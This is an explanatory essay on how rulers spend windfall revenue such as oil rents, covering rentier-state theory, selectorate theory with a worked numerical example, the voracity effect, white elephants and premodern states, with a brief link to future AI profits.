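# How autocracies and democracies spend windfall wealth, and what that implies for AI profits

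## Windfalls, rents and the ways a ruler can spend them

A windfall is a large, sudden gain in a government's income that comes mostly from sources other than taxes on its people's work. It can come from a jump in the price of oil, the discovery of a silver mine, the capture of an enemy's treasury or the sale of a stretch of coast. Governments have put such money into schools, pensions, palaces, armies and foreign bank accounts, and political scientists disagree about why their choices differ. One influential answer is that the choice depends on the size of the winning coalition, the group of people a ruler has to satisfy to stay in office. This group can range from a few generals and relatives to millions of voters.

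In 2026 the Canadian province of Alberta had a windfall that its people had done very little to bring about. In February its government expected a deficit of C$9.4 billion for the year, assuming that the North American benchmark oil price would average US$60.50 a barrel. Conflict between the United States and Iran then drove prices up, and by November the province expected a surplus of C$8.5 billion, as Johnson reported in *Alberta expecting $18B budget turnaround propelled by oil royalties* (2026).

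Most of the money in a case like this is rent, which in economics means income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. A flat beside a railway station lets for more than an identical flat an hour away, though the landlord has done nothing to earn the difference. Likewise, if a barrel of oil costs $20 to produce and sells for $60, $40 of the price is rent. If a war lifts the price to $100 and the cost stays the same, the rent doubles. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, traces the point to Adam Smith, who held that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from them. Rent need not be sudden, though, since an oilfield can yield it steadily for fifty years.

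A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, whether or not they support the government. Street lighting is the usual example. Economists also require that one person's use not reduce another's, but researchers who study political regimes tend to drop that condition and count clean water and basic schooling too. A private good goes only to chosen people, such as a government job for a minister's nephew or a road contract for a loyal businessman. An elite project is spending that mainly increases the status, security or wealth of rulers and their circle, such as a palace that only the ruling family and its guests enter.

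### The rentier state and the resource curse

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy published an essay on Iran's development that gave the phrase "rentier state" its modern meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Oil fitted the description well because its production had few ties to the rest of the economy, so government revenue could grow while domestic industry stagnated. The essay was mostly about industry, and its political argument appears only briefly, at the end, as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Mahdavy argued that a government that can fund itself without taxing its citizens is independent of them and has more to spend on bribing pressure groups and coercing dissidents.

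Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist who later became prime minister, and the political economist Giacomo Luciani developed the idea of the rentier state in a 1987 volume. Beblawi set four conditions for such a state. Rents must predominate in the economy and come from abroad. Only a few people produce them, while the majority distribute or use them, and the government is the main recipient. The foreign origin matters because rent from abroad can support a country that produces little else, whereas domestic rent only redistributes money within an economy that must already be productive. The Arab oil states of the time fitted these conditions closely. Oil supplied over 90 per cent of their budget revenue and employed no more than 2 or 3 per cent of their workers.

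This led to the theory's best-known claim, "no representation without taxation", which reverses the American colonists' slogan. Beblawi argued that people who pay almost no tax demand less of a say. The governments he described still provided schools, health care and infrastructure free or nearly free, usually at an adequate standard and sometimes an excellent one. They also used the same revenue to hand out private favours.

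Oil is only one source of rents. Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* adds earnings from state investment funds, fees from trade routes such as the Suez Canal, foreign aid and land sales. On this view, Jordan depends on rents even though it has little oil, because its government receives foreign aid from the United States and the Gulf that takes little work to earn.

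The resource curse is a later and broader claim, that natural wealth tends to damage a country's economy, government or society. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, traces the term to a 1993 book by Richard Auty. Two years later, the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner reported that countries more dependent on resource exports in 1970 had grown more slowly over the next two decades. Ross draws a narrower conclusion from the evidence. Petroleum seems to make authoritarian regimes last longer, to increase some kinds of corruption and to be associated with the outbreak of civil conflict in poorer countries. He finds the case weak for most other minerals.

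Smith and Waldner doubt even the political part of the resource curse. They point out that oil producers in Latin America became democratic, including Mexico after a long dictatorship, as did Indonesia, and they argue that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The debate is unsettled, but it is mostly about growth, regimes and war. A dictatorship that oil keeps in power may spend its revenue on clinics or on yachts, so knowing whether the curse exists would not by itself tell us where the money goes.

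### What the money can buy

The main uses of a windfall are services and subsidies, payments to supporters, security forces, war, monuments, savings, tax cuts and hidden wealth. Most governments combine several of them.

Newfoundland and Labrador, another Canadian oil province, favoured services in 2026. The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador expects oil windfall, balanced budget after soaring prices* (2026) reports that spending was about C$704 million above plan because of health-care costs, inflation and new cost-of-living measures. Kuwait in the early 1950s is a purer case of paying supporters. Its ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, wanted the notable families to have a stake in the new state, so the government bought land from them at prices that, according to Beblawi, had little to do with the market. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later copied the method.

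Mahdavy meant security forces when he wrote of coercion. War is a separate use because its soldiers fight foreign enemies, and it can absorb almost any sum. Euronews' *Russia's new budget sets record military spending for Ukraine war* (2026) describes a recent example. Monuments leave the most visible trace of a ruler's spending, and often the only one that survives from ancient states.

A ruler who saves a windfall postpones the choice of how to spend it. Nigeria set up an account to hold the extra income it earns when oil sells above the price assumed in its budget, and the account once contained billions of dollars. In June 2026, after months of very high prices, it held $535,823.39, the same amount as the previous August, according to Daily Trust's *Nigeria* (2026). The newspaper found no public record of how much extra the country had earned, so Nigerian citizens cannot check where the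 money went. This does not prove theft, because a government can legally spend a windfall on debt payments and its ordinary budget.

A government can also pass the money to its citizens by taxing them less or never introducing taxes. Daoud cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that taxes raise less than 5 per cent of GDP in the Gulf states, against about 25 per cent in advanced economies. Hidden wealth is the hardest use to observe, though it is sometimes widely known. Beblawi quotes a report that a Gulf prince who headed a ministry could, by common acceptance, draw on its budget or take a share of its large projects.

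Some favours never pass through a budget, so a study of public spending alone will miss them. In the Gulf states of the 1980s, the law let foreign companies sell their goods only through local agents, and a family that secured the agency for a popular make of car could grow rich without receiving any money from the treasury. In *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, Malik counts this sort of government manipulation of the economy as a source of rents alongside oil and aid.

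### Why the same spending can be public or private

Real spending is hard to sort into these categories because one expense can serve several purposes. A temple may glorify a king, but building it can also give farmers paid work hauling stone in the idle season, and the finished temple can give scattered villages a shared festival. The same army may defend the whole country and protect the ruling family from the rest of the country.

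Whether a subsidy is a public or a private good can depend on whether one counts all residents or only citizens. Foreign workers have long done much of the productive work in the Gulf, but Beblawi observed that the benefits of oil hardly extended to them. Restrictions on them tightened in the 1970s, when the region was richer. More recently, Kuwait has planned to raise the price of fuel for expatriates but not for citizens. Cheap petrol would then be a public good for citizens but not for residents as a whole.

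Spending on public services can also benefit insiders through the contracts. A hospital may treat anyone who walks in, even though the contract to build it went, at twice the proper price, to a company in the name of the minister's son. Beblawi describes arrangements of roughly this kind. The whole sum appears in national accounts as health spending, and working out how much of it was a favour requires knowing what the building should have cost, a figure that usually nobody has published.

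Official labels don't help much either. When Kuwait's unofficial stock exchange, the Souk al-Manakh, collapsed in 1982, the government compensated "small" investors, which it defined as anyone owed up to two million dinars, then about $6.75 million.

Public jobs are hard to classify. The Iraqi state employs about 40 per cent of the country's workers and pays them twice what private firms do, which Daoud treats as a clumsy way of distributing oil income, with little productive work in return. Each job is a private good, but a government that hands out jobs on this scale is no longer rewarding a small clique. Spending on the general population to weaken support for any challenge to the regime is called mass co-optation. A ruler may do it for entirely selfish reasons, but the spending should still be classified by who benefits and who is left out, because a vaccine works just as well whatever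 the motive for buying it.

Ross warns that governments deliberately conceal or misreport the size and use of their resource revenues. They can also hide income by selling fuel cheaply at home and understating its value, so a large subsidy never appears as spending. Records are likely to be least reliable where rulers have the most to hide, which is a problem for every comparison between open and closed regimes.

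### Share, amount per person and counterfactual

Even with perfect accounts, the statement that a government "spent its windfall on the people" could mean three things: that a large share of the money went to public goods, that each person received a large amount, or that the government did things for them that it would not otherwise have done. A government can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

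A government can spend a large share of a windfall on its people and still spend little on each of them. Daily Trust estimates that Nigeria's oil brought in $3.6 billion more than budgeted over six months of 2026, before costs, or about $15 for each of its roughly 240 million people. Newfoundland and Labrador, with little more than half a million people, expected more than C$1 billion extra over its financial year, or about C$1,800 each. If Nigeria had spent all of its gain on clinics and the province only a tenth, the province would still have spent several times as much per person. The share a ruler spends on the public is therefore some evidence of the ruler's priorities but very little evidence of how well people live. A very rich autocracy can build good hospitals with a small fraction of its income.

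Measures of the income can mislead in the same way. Ross notes that the United States produces more oil per person than Nigeria but exports less of it, because Americans use their own oil. Ranking countries by exports rather than output per person therefore makes Nigeria look like the oil-rich one.

It is even harder to know what would have happened without the windfall. In March 2026 Russia's finance ministry asked government departments to propose spending cuts of 10 per cent. By then the state had run up a deficit of 3.45 trillion roubles in two months, 91 per cent of the limit planned for the whole year. The cuts were never made. Kommersant's *Длинный нефтедоллар* (2026), an analysis of what Russia gained from the jump in energy prices, attributes this mainly to the change in world markets and partly to an 18 per cent rise in revenue from outside oil and gas.

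On paper, much of that windfall let the state keep paying for things it would otherwise have cut. Kommersant thought that public employees, pensioners and people on benefits stood to lose from cuts. The oil money in effect paid for pensions if the Kremlin would otherwise have cut them to protect the army, and for the war if it would have trimmed the army instead. The budget looks the same in both cases. Naharnet's *As war strains Kremlin finances, Putin reaches for cash to fund govt* (2026) reported that the state was also raising taxes on mining companies and better-off citizens that autumn, which makes it even harder to tell what the oil money paid for.

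The same problem arises in democracies, in a milder form. Newfoundland and Labrador turned an expected deficit of C$688 million into a surplus of C$78 million while spending C$704 million more than planned. It therefore had nearly C$1.5 billion of additional revenue and used about half of it to avoid borrowing. Some of the extra health spending would surely have happened anyway, with borrowed money. Researchers address this, where possible, by comparing places that received a windfall with similar places that did not.

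### One-off gains and regular surpluses

A windfall also differs from a surplus that arrives every year. Newfoundland and Labrador collects both from the same wells. It expected more than C$3 billion in oil revenue, a quarter of its income, and only about a third of that was a surprise. Egypt's windfall was a one-time sale: in February 2024 it agreed to sell a tract of its northern coast for $35 billion to investors led by an Abu Dhabi state fund. The grain that an ancient king took from peasants at each harvest was not a windfall, because it was regular and came from taxing their work.

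A sensible ruler would spend a regular surplus differently from a single payment. A regular surplus can support teachers, pensions and a standing army, while a single payment suits a building, a war chest or a fund. A government that hires thousands of people after one good year must still pay them the next. In *Nigeria*, an opinion article written when oil passed $110 a barrel, Olatubosun (2026) complains that earlier Nigerian booms too often ended with few savings, more debt and little gain for households. An investment fund can turn a single payment into regular income. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2016 that he wanted investments to become the source of government revenue.

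Whether revenue counts as a windfall is partly a matter of bookkeeping, because a windfall is a gain over some expectation and governments usually set the expectation themselves. In April 2026 Nigeria's legislators raised the oil price assumed in the budget from $64.85 to $75 a barrel and increased total spending. About $10 a barrel that would have been a windfall became ordinary income, already committed. Russia has gone the other way and assumed $50 for next year, a figure that President Vladimir Putin called "super-conservative", when oil was selling for around $100. A comparison of how two countries spend their windfalls can therefore mislead if their budgets set expected prices differently.

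People now ask these questions about AI because some writers expect a few companies and states to earn enormous profits from systems that replace human labour. A government funded by those profits might need its people's work and taxes as little as an oil state does.

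## Models of how rulers divide a surplus

Selectorate theory, which four political scientists set out in full in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, is the main formal account of why rulers spend differently. It describes a political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) assume that every leader wants to stay in power, since a politician can achieve little out of office. They then work out how such leaders would spend public money.

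In a directly elected presidency, the selectorate (S) is the electorate and the winning coalition (W) is about half of it. A British-style prime minister can win with half the voters in half the districts, or a quarter of the electorate. A military junta may have a selectorate of a few hundred officers and a coalition of ten. A dictatorship that holds rigged elections has a tiny coalition and a huge selectorate, because almost anyone could in principle rise into the inner circle. According to the theory, leaders like this last arrangement best.

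### Why private payments become expensive

Suppose a leader has $1,000 and could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can pay them $100 each, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, she can pay them only $10 each, so they will prefer the public good. At fifty supporters, the two options are worth the same to them. Each additional supporter makes it more expensive to pay everyone in the coalition a given amount, but the public good costs the same however many people benefit. A leader with a large coalition therefore builds sewers, even if she cares nothing for her people, because bribing all her supporters would cost too much.

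Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite Gary Cox's history of nineteenth-century Britain as an illustration. At the start of the century, some parliamentary districts had only a handful of voters, and members of parliament spent much of their time on private bills for particular constituents. As reforms enlarged the districts, bribery and private bills both declined, and general government policy replaced them.

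Robert Bates described African governments that bought farmers' crops at below world market prices, then offered cheap loans, seed and fertiliser to compensate. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer. The subsidies also cost money, but officials could withhold them from farmers who supported their political opponents.

### Why supporters settle for less than the whole budget

A leader also wants to keep some money for herself. To remove her, a rival must win over at least one member of her coalition. He can promise to spend the entire budget on his backers as soon as he takes office, but he cannot credibly promise to keep them in his coalition afterwards. Leaders have preferences about whom to work with, based on anything from friendship to ideology, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that nobody knows a new leader's preferences until he is in power. He then replaces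 many of the people who put him there with people he likes better.

If everyone in the selectorate is equally likely to be chosen, a defector's chance of keeping a place under the rival is W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With a coalition of 100 and a selectorate of 10,000, that chance is 1 per cent. The present leader has already chosen her coalition, so its members can expect her payments for as long as she lasts. She can therefore pay them much less than the rival is offering and still keep their support. The threat of exclusion is weaker in a democracy, because about half the selectorate gets into any winning coalition and those left out can still use the roads and schools.

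One odd consequence is that the leader can pay patient supporters less today, because the more they care about future payments, the more they fear losing them.

These results hold when the coalition is no more than about half the selectorate. If the rules required 80 per cent support to install a new leader, an incumbent could survive by holding a blocking minority of just over 20 per cent. Raising W would then shrink the group she had to please, and the effects would reverse. The theory's founders think such systems are rare.

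### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers and includes the personal preferences only to explain why a new leader reshuffles his coalition. A supporter who receives x units of a public good and z units of a private good values them at √x + √z. Because of the square roots, each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. A unit of the public good costs p. A unit of the private good costs W, because each of the W supporters must receive one.

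The leader gets the most loyalty for her money when the last dollar spent on each good adds the same value. This happens when the public good's share of coalition spending is

W / (W + p).

With p = 1,000, a leader with 1,000 supporters splits the money equally. One with fewer leans towards private payments.

She must also decide how much of her budget, R, to spend on the coalition at all. Call this amount M. A supporter who stays gets the benefits of M in every period. One who defects gets the benefits of the rival's whole budget once. After that, the defector either finds a place in the rebuilt coalition, with probability W/S, or is left with only the public good, which gives a fraction W/(W + p) of what members enjoy. On average, the defector's later benefits are therefore a fraction q of a loyal supporter's, where

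q = W/S + (1 − W/S) × W/(W + p).

Let δ be the weight that a supporter places on the next period compared with this one. The leader spends just enough to make staying as attractive as defecting, which gives

√(M/R) = (1 − δ) / (1 − δq).

The table shows the results for p = 1,000 and δ = 0.5.

| Coalition and selectorate | Public goods | Private payments | Leader's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 4.3% | 43.0% | 52.7% |
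| 100 of 10,000 | 2.5% | 25.2% | 72.3% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 23.8% | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| 1 million of 2 million | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first two regimes have the same number of supporters to pay, but the larger selectorate makes those supporters easier to replace, so the leader keeps much more. With a $1 billion budget, each of the 100 supporters in the second regime gets about $2.5 million. In the last regime, each of the million supporters gets about $1 in private payments, and the government spends nearly everything on services.

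The percentages depend heavily on the invented numbers. With δ = 0.9, the leader in the second regime would keep almost 99 per cent of the budget. The ranking of the regimes is more robust than any single percentage, but it compares shares of the budget rather than amounts. The second regime would need about forty times the revenue of the last to spend as much on public goods.

In this version, a permanent increase in revenue leaves the percentages unchanged, so a leader who kept 72 per cent of the old budget also keeps 72 per cent of the new money. Suppose instead that the budget of the regime with 100 supporters out of 10,000 doubles for only one period. The rival can promise twice as much today, but a place in the leader's coalition will be worth no more tomorrow than it was before. To stop her supporters from defecting, the leader must spend about 61 per cent of the extra money on her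 coalition, mostly in private payments. She keeps about 39 per cent, a smaller share than she would keep of a permanent increase.

### What the leader's share buys

The theory doesn't specify how a leader uses her discretionary money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that she may save some of it for a crisis, when she suddenly has to reward her cronies, but she could equally buy a yacht, build a cathedral or fund a network of rural clinics. In the example, the theory therefore leaves 72 per cent of the autocrat's budget unexplained, but almost none of the democrat's.

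Autocracies should therefore differ from one another much more than democracies do. If one dictator builds hospitals and another builds palaces, both may be paying their coalitions what the theory predicts and spending the rest as they like. This makes the theory hard to refute with a single well-run autocracy, but also limits what we can learn from it about autocracies. A better test is whether rulers with small coalitions pay their insiders far more than they pay everyone else.

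### Revolt, coordination goods and free resources

A leader who satisfies her coalition can still be overthrown by a popular uprising. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) added this danger to the model. There, public goods please people and also make them more productive, which raises tax revenue. Some public goods, called coordination goods, also help people organise. Examples include a free press and freedom of assembly. People who want to join a protest in the next town can do so only if they hear about it and can get there.

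Citizens revolt when the gain, allowing for the chance of failure, outweighs what they give up by revolting. A ruler can reduce the gain by providing more public goods, or reduce the chance of success by providing fewer. In one simulation, leaders with fewer than 39 supporters were safe because their discontented subjects could not organise, and leaders with more than 662 were safe because their people were fairly content. Leaders in between faced revolt unless they provided the same level of public goods as a leader at one of these two thresholds. Those with up to 494 supporters did best by cutting public goods to the level for 39 supporters, while those with more than 494 did best by raising them to the level for 662. These thresholds come from invented parameters and do not describe any country.

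Rulers lose less revenue by censoring and isolating citizens when they have free resources, which are revenues such as oil rents and foreign aid that need little work from citizens. Censorship and isolation make people less productive, which reduces tax revenue, but an oilfield produces just as much under censorship. In a companion article, *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that leaders with small coalitions and plenty of free resources will usually respond to the threat of revolt by cutting coordination goods, such as a free press. Leaders who have larger coalitions or depend on taxes will usually expand public goods.

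Expanding or cutting public goods tends to change the regime itself. A ruler who expands them has to please both her inner circle, which wants favours, and the public, which wants services. Enlarging the coalition removes this conflict, so expansion can lead to democracy. A ruler who cuts public goods has to compensate her supporters with private payments, which makes them more afraid of exclusion and more loyal. If she then shrinks the coalition, the supporters who remain can also gain, although none of them can be sure of remaining. For example, in July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein read out the names of 68 alleged plotters at a meeting of the country's leading figures. Guards removed them, those left in the hall cheered, and the regime later executed 22 of the accused.

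A weakness of the extension is that it models only one public good, whereas a real government can close newspapers while opening clinics. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith accept that public health does little to help people organise, and their statistical tests use measures such as civil liberties, radios and strikes. The argument therefore gives a strong reason to expect an oil-rich autocrat to censor the press, but a much weaker one to expect her to neglect hospitals.

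### Buying off the whole population

Rentier theory also starts from the fact that oil frees a ruler from dependence on taxpayers, but it predicts that the ruler will use the money to win over the general public, as Beblawi described in the Gulf. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that oil makes the subjects of a narrow regime more eager to revolt, because they receive little of the money now and would receive much more under a democracy. Rentier theorists, by contrast, expect untaxed and well-supplied citizens to be less interested in revolt. Both sides expect oil to help the ruler stay in power, so the long rule of oil-rich autocrats cannot settle the argument, and how they spend the money is better evidence.

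Selectorate theory fits the Gulf monarchies poorly. They have small coalitions and enormous free resources, which should favour repression and private payments, yet they built good public services. A defender of the theory could attribute the services to the rulers' discretionary money, or point out that repression and good services can coexist. Either reply reconciles the theory with the Gulf cases but weakens its predictions about public services. Rentier theory has the opposite problem, because it does not explain why some oil-rich rulers give their people almost nothing. Some scholars trace the difference between generous and ungenerous rulers to the kind of threat they face.

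### When several groups can reach the money

*Are Windfalls a Curse?* (Tornell and Lane, 1994) replaces the single leader with several powerful groups that can all draw on the national budget, such as spending ministries, provincial governments or state-owned companies. Each group can leave money in the common fund, where it earns a good return but other groups can take it, or move it into its own projects or secret accounts, where it earns less but is safe.

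Suppose two groups share a common fund that earns 7 per cent a year, while money they hide privately earns 4 per cent. Each group can take 3 per cent of the fund every year and still leave the other a return of 4 per cent, the same as hidden money earns. Together they take 6 per cent, so the fund grows by 1 per cent a year. If a boom then raises the fund's return to 9 per cent, each group can take 5 per cent without provoking the other to grab everything. Total withdrawals rise by four points to 10 per cent, although the return rose by only two, and the fund shrinks by 1 per cent a year.

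Tornell and Lane call this the voracity effect. With n groups, withdrawals rise by n/(n − 1) times the gain. The effect is worst with two groups, where the ratio is 2, and falls to about 1.1 with ten. The groups are behaving rationally, even if they know the boom is temporary, because a group that held back would leave more for the others. No group ends up better off, because the move into poor investments cancels the whole gain.

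In the model of *Power, Growth, and the Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell 1996), a person who controls the budget alone spreads a temporary windfall over many years, because nobody else can take what he saves. He does this even if he is not benevolent. This gives concentrated power an advantage that is missing from the simple selectorate model. *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell 1999), a later version, also finds that diluting power among the groups leads to faster growth. Together, the two papers imply that one controller is best for saving, two rivals are worst, and a larger number of rivals does less damage than two. In the 1996 paper, the voracity effect appears only if the groups are sufficiently willing to shift their spending from one period to another.

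Seven countries served as a test of the idea. In July 1975 a frost destroyed many of Brazil's coffee trees, and world prices roughly tripled over the next two years. New trees take about four years to grow, so other producers could tell the boom was temporary. In Cameroon, President Ahmadou Ahidjo had jailed his main opponents and abolished the federal system, and the country saved part of its gain. Costa Rica had some two hundred autonomous public institutions, created to check the president, and it spent more than its whole windfall. So did Côte d'Ivoire, which one man nominally controlled, but where powerful party figures were competing to succeed him.

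During the oil boom a few years later, Indonesia under Suharto saved while Mexico and Nigeria overspent. Two rival Nigerian regions each got a steel mill. Planners expected each mill to cost $1 billion, but they cost $4 billion and $2 billion, and neither ever ran above a quarter of capacity.

Chile is the most useful case because it overspent one copper windfall, under the elected president Eduardo Frei in the 1960s, and saved another, under the dictator Augusto Pinochet in the 1980s. All three governments that saved their windfalls were dictatorships, which challenges the assumption that democracies handle windfalls better. But Tornell and Lane measured whether countries saved, and a dictator's savings may never reach the public.

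Seven countries is also a small sample, and the authors chose ones whose power structures other scholars already agreed on. They found that formal labels such as "federal" or "dictatorship" had no predictive power, so they had to judge who really controlled the budget. Hindsight may bias that judgment, because a historian who knows that a country squandered its money may be quicker to notice powerful factions there.

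### White elephants as credible favours

A white elephant is a project that costs society more than it is worth. *White Elephants* (Robinson and Torvik 2017, a corrected version of a paper first circulated in 2002) attributes these projects more to rulers' calculation than to their megalomania, which journalists tend to blame.

In one model, two politicians from different regions compete in an election. The incumbent would like to promise money to voters in his own region, but they know he will prefer to keep it once he has won. He can build them a factory instead. If the factory is profitable, his opponent would also keep it running, so the voters lose nothing by supporting the opponent. If it loses money, the opponent would close it. The incumbent would keep funding it because he cares somewhat about incomes in his own region, so its workers need him to win.

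To use invented figures, suppose a factory loses $2 million a year and raises local incomes by $8 million. A politician from the region who values each dollar of local income at 30 cents of his own counts the benefit as $2.4 million, so he keeps the factory open. His rival places no value on that income and shuts the factory to save $2 million. If the factory lost $5 million a year, both would shut it. A project therefore has to lose enough money that the rival would abandon it, but not so much that its builder would too.

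A windfall makes this strategy more attractive because it increases the rents a politician would lose with his office, so he will waste more to improve his chances of winning. Robinson and Torvik also predict that a country rich in productive workers will build fewer white elephants than one rich in oil, because putting productive people to work in a useless factory is expensive.

Their examples fit a political motive. Under one plan in Ghana, hides would have travelled more than 500 miles south to a tannery, the leather 200 miles back north to a shoe factory, and the shoes 200 miles south again to their main market. In Zambia, officials built a battery factory although a study had concluded that its location would make it uneconomic. In Kenya, the home provinces of President Jomo Kenyatta and those of his successor, Daniel arap Moi, each held a third of the population. Kenyatta's provinces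 received 44 per cent of road spending under his rule. In 1986, several years into Moi's rule, they received 16 per cent and Moi's received 67 per cent. The Kenyan figures show that each ruler favoured his home provinces, but not that the roads were useless.

The model depends on an election, which limits where it applies, but the same logic could work in a dictatorship if supporters expected a successor to close their factory. It suits projects that need continuing subsidies and employ many people. It fits a palace much less well, because a finished palace employs few people and the next ruler will want to keep it.

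Tornell and Lane explain white elephants as a way for one group to move money out of reach of the others, often through kickbacks. In their account, the useless steel mill gets built because nobody controls the whole budget, whereas the incumbent in Robinson and Torvik's model controls all of it and bears the whole cost. Giving a single controller the whole budget would therefore solve the first problem but not the second.

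### Do large coalitions get public goods or club goods?

Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, challenge the selectorate model's prediction that leaders of inclusive regimes, such as democracies, will rely on public goods. They argue that this prediction depends on a few peculiar modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. Without those choices, these leaders will not necessarily rely on public goods, although they may be more likely to provide club goods. Club goods are benefits that members of a group share and outsiders cannot use, such as a tax break for homeowners or a generous pension for one industry.

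The standard model largely leaves out such goods, because its benefits go either to everyone or to individuals chosen separately. A small change to the worked example shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose the leader with a million supporters out of two million can restrict a service to those supporters, and the restricted version costs slightly less than the universal one. She will choose the restricted version, and people outside her coalition will get nothing. Her supporters then have reason to fear exclusion again, so she can keep their loyalty by spending 44 per cent of the budget and take the other 56 per cent for herself, compared with a tenth of one per cent when services were universal.

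No real democracy looks like that. The secret ballot hides who voted for whom, and a bus route also serves people who voted for the losing side. But governments can often aim benefits at a region, an age group or an industry, so a large coalition protects the people outside it less than the original model implies. Arena and Nicoletti still think that the size of the winning coalition matters, but they object to the inference that everyone benefits when a government needs many supporters.

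### What each model predicts

The models differ partly because they are based on different facts about power, such as how many supporters a leader needs or how many groups can draw on the budget. The table gives each model's prediction for a windfall and a finding that would count against the model.

| Model | Condition | Predicted use of a windfall | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectorate theory (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Small coalition, large selectorate | Large discretionary share for the leader, private payments to insiders, a small share for public goods | Insiders gain no more than the public |
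| Selectorate theory (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Large coalition | Mostly public goods | Most of the money goes to selected groups |
| Free-resources extension (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith) | Threat of revolt, small coalition, oil or aid revenue | More private payments and fewer coordination goods | Threatened oil autocrats free the press |
| Rentier theory | State lives on rents from abroad | Services, subsidies and low taxes for citizens in return for quiet | Oil-rich rulers leave most citizens with little and still face no unrest |
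| Voracity effect (Tornell and Lane) | One controller of the budget | Saving | Single controllers spend temporary gains at once |
| Voracity effect (Tornell and Lane) | Two or more groups with access to the budget | Spending rises by more than the windfall | Divided governments save |
| White elephants (Robinson and Torvik) | Contested office that brings large rents | Loss-making projects in the incumbent's own region | Successors from rival regions keep the projects running |
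| Club-goods critique (Arena and Nicoletti) | Large coalition, benefits that can exclude outsiders | Possibly benefits for the groups that support the government | Supporters and opponents gain equally |

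## Monuments and public works in premodern states

Selectorate theory and rentier theory both come from the study of modern politics. Premodern states offer a separate test of both, because very few let ordinary people choose a ruler, but their sources of income varied widely. Some relied on taxes from millions of farmers, and others on royal estates, plunder or control of a trade route.

The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in a 1988 book, *Of Rule and Revenue*, that the source of a ruler's income affects how hard he has to bargain. A king who lives on taxes needs thousands of households to hand over part of what they produce. They can hide grain or move away, and catching them is expensive. It is often cheaper to give them something in return, such as roads or famine relief, and to show them that their neighbours are paying too. Levi called the result quasi-voluntary compliance,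 in which most people pay because the exchange seems fair, and the ruler punishes those who don't. As in rentier theory, a king who lives on mines or great estates has much less need to bargain.

A farmer with no say in who rules counts for little in selectorate theory, but he matters in Levi's account if the treasury depends on his harvest.

### Thirty premodern states

In *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, Blanton and Fargher (2009) tested Levi's argument on 30 states, ranging from New Kingdom Egypt to nineteenth-century African kingdoms. The two anthropologists spent nearly a year choosing states that had at least three levels of administration and good records of their revenue, services and government. They usually took the earliest well-described state in a region and left out those that European colonisers had heavily reorganised. Ten of the 30 were in sub-Saharan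 Africa and none in Central Asia, where the records were too poor.

Revenue counted as internal if it came from taxing the general population's crops, crafts, market sales or labour. External revenue came from the ruler's own estates, empire, trade monopolies, taxes on international trade, or the labour of groups such as palace slaves. Income from a king's private farm therefore counted as external even if the farm lay beside his palace. Fourteen states had mainly external revenue, nine had mainly internal revenue and seven had a mixture.

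The public goods score adds up ten items, each scored from 1 (absent or insignificant) to 3 (available to most households). Roads and water control each have three items, for the capital, the middle of the territory and its edges, so a state could not score well by building only in the capital. The rest cover public safety, redistribution, and other benefits such as hospitals and temple endowments. Blanton and Fargher left out military defence because every state provided it. A separate score, from 6 to 18, measures control over the ruler, including whether people could judge and remove him and whether he lived modestly.

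| State | Main revenue | Public goods (10–30) | Control over ruler (6–18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, AD 69–192 | Internal | 24 | 12 |
| Mughal Empire, 1556–1658 | Internal | 23.5 | 9.5 |
| Inca Empire, 1438–1532 | Mixed | 22 | 8 |
| Athens, 403–322 BC | Mixed | 20 | 18 |
| New Kingdom Egypt, 1479–1213 BC | External | 20 | 8 |
| Tibet, 1792–1951 | Internal | 19.5 | 6 |
| England, 1327–1336 | External | 11 | 8.5 |
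| Lamu, a Swahili port, 1800–1870 | External | 10 | 14.5 |

States with internal or mixed revenue scored an average of 20.1 for public goods, compared with 13.2 for states with external revenue. The correlation between revenue source and public goods was 0.79, so revenue source statistically accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation in the scores. However, the scores measure how widely services reached, not the share of its income a state spent on them.

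Control over the ruler was a much weaker predictor of public goods, with a correlation of 0.40, which accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation. Athens had the most tightly controlled leaders in the sample, but seven states outscored it on public goods, including the Roman and Mughal empires. Lamu restrained its ruler and had the lowest possible public goods score, while Tibet did almost the reverse. In their earlier book on the same 30 states, *Collective Action in the Formation of Pre-Modern States*, Blanton and Fargher accept that the results on controlling rulers differ from what they expected from the theory.

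This is some evidence against the view that rulers provide services because many people can remove them. It does not refute selectorate theory, because a small winning coalition can also control a ruler. For example, a council of rich merchants could tightly constrain a ruler without wanting roads for villagers.

Egypt is the clearest exception to the revenue pattern. It scores 20, while the next highest state with external revenue, Tokugawa Japan, scores 16.5. Egypt would still be an exception if temple endowments, which may have done little for farmers, were excluded, because they fall under a single item and removing them would lower its score by at most two points.

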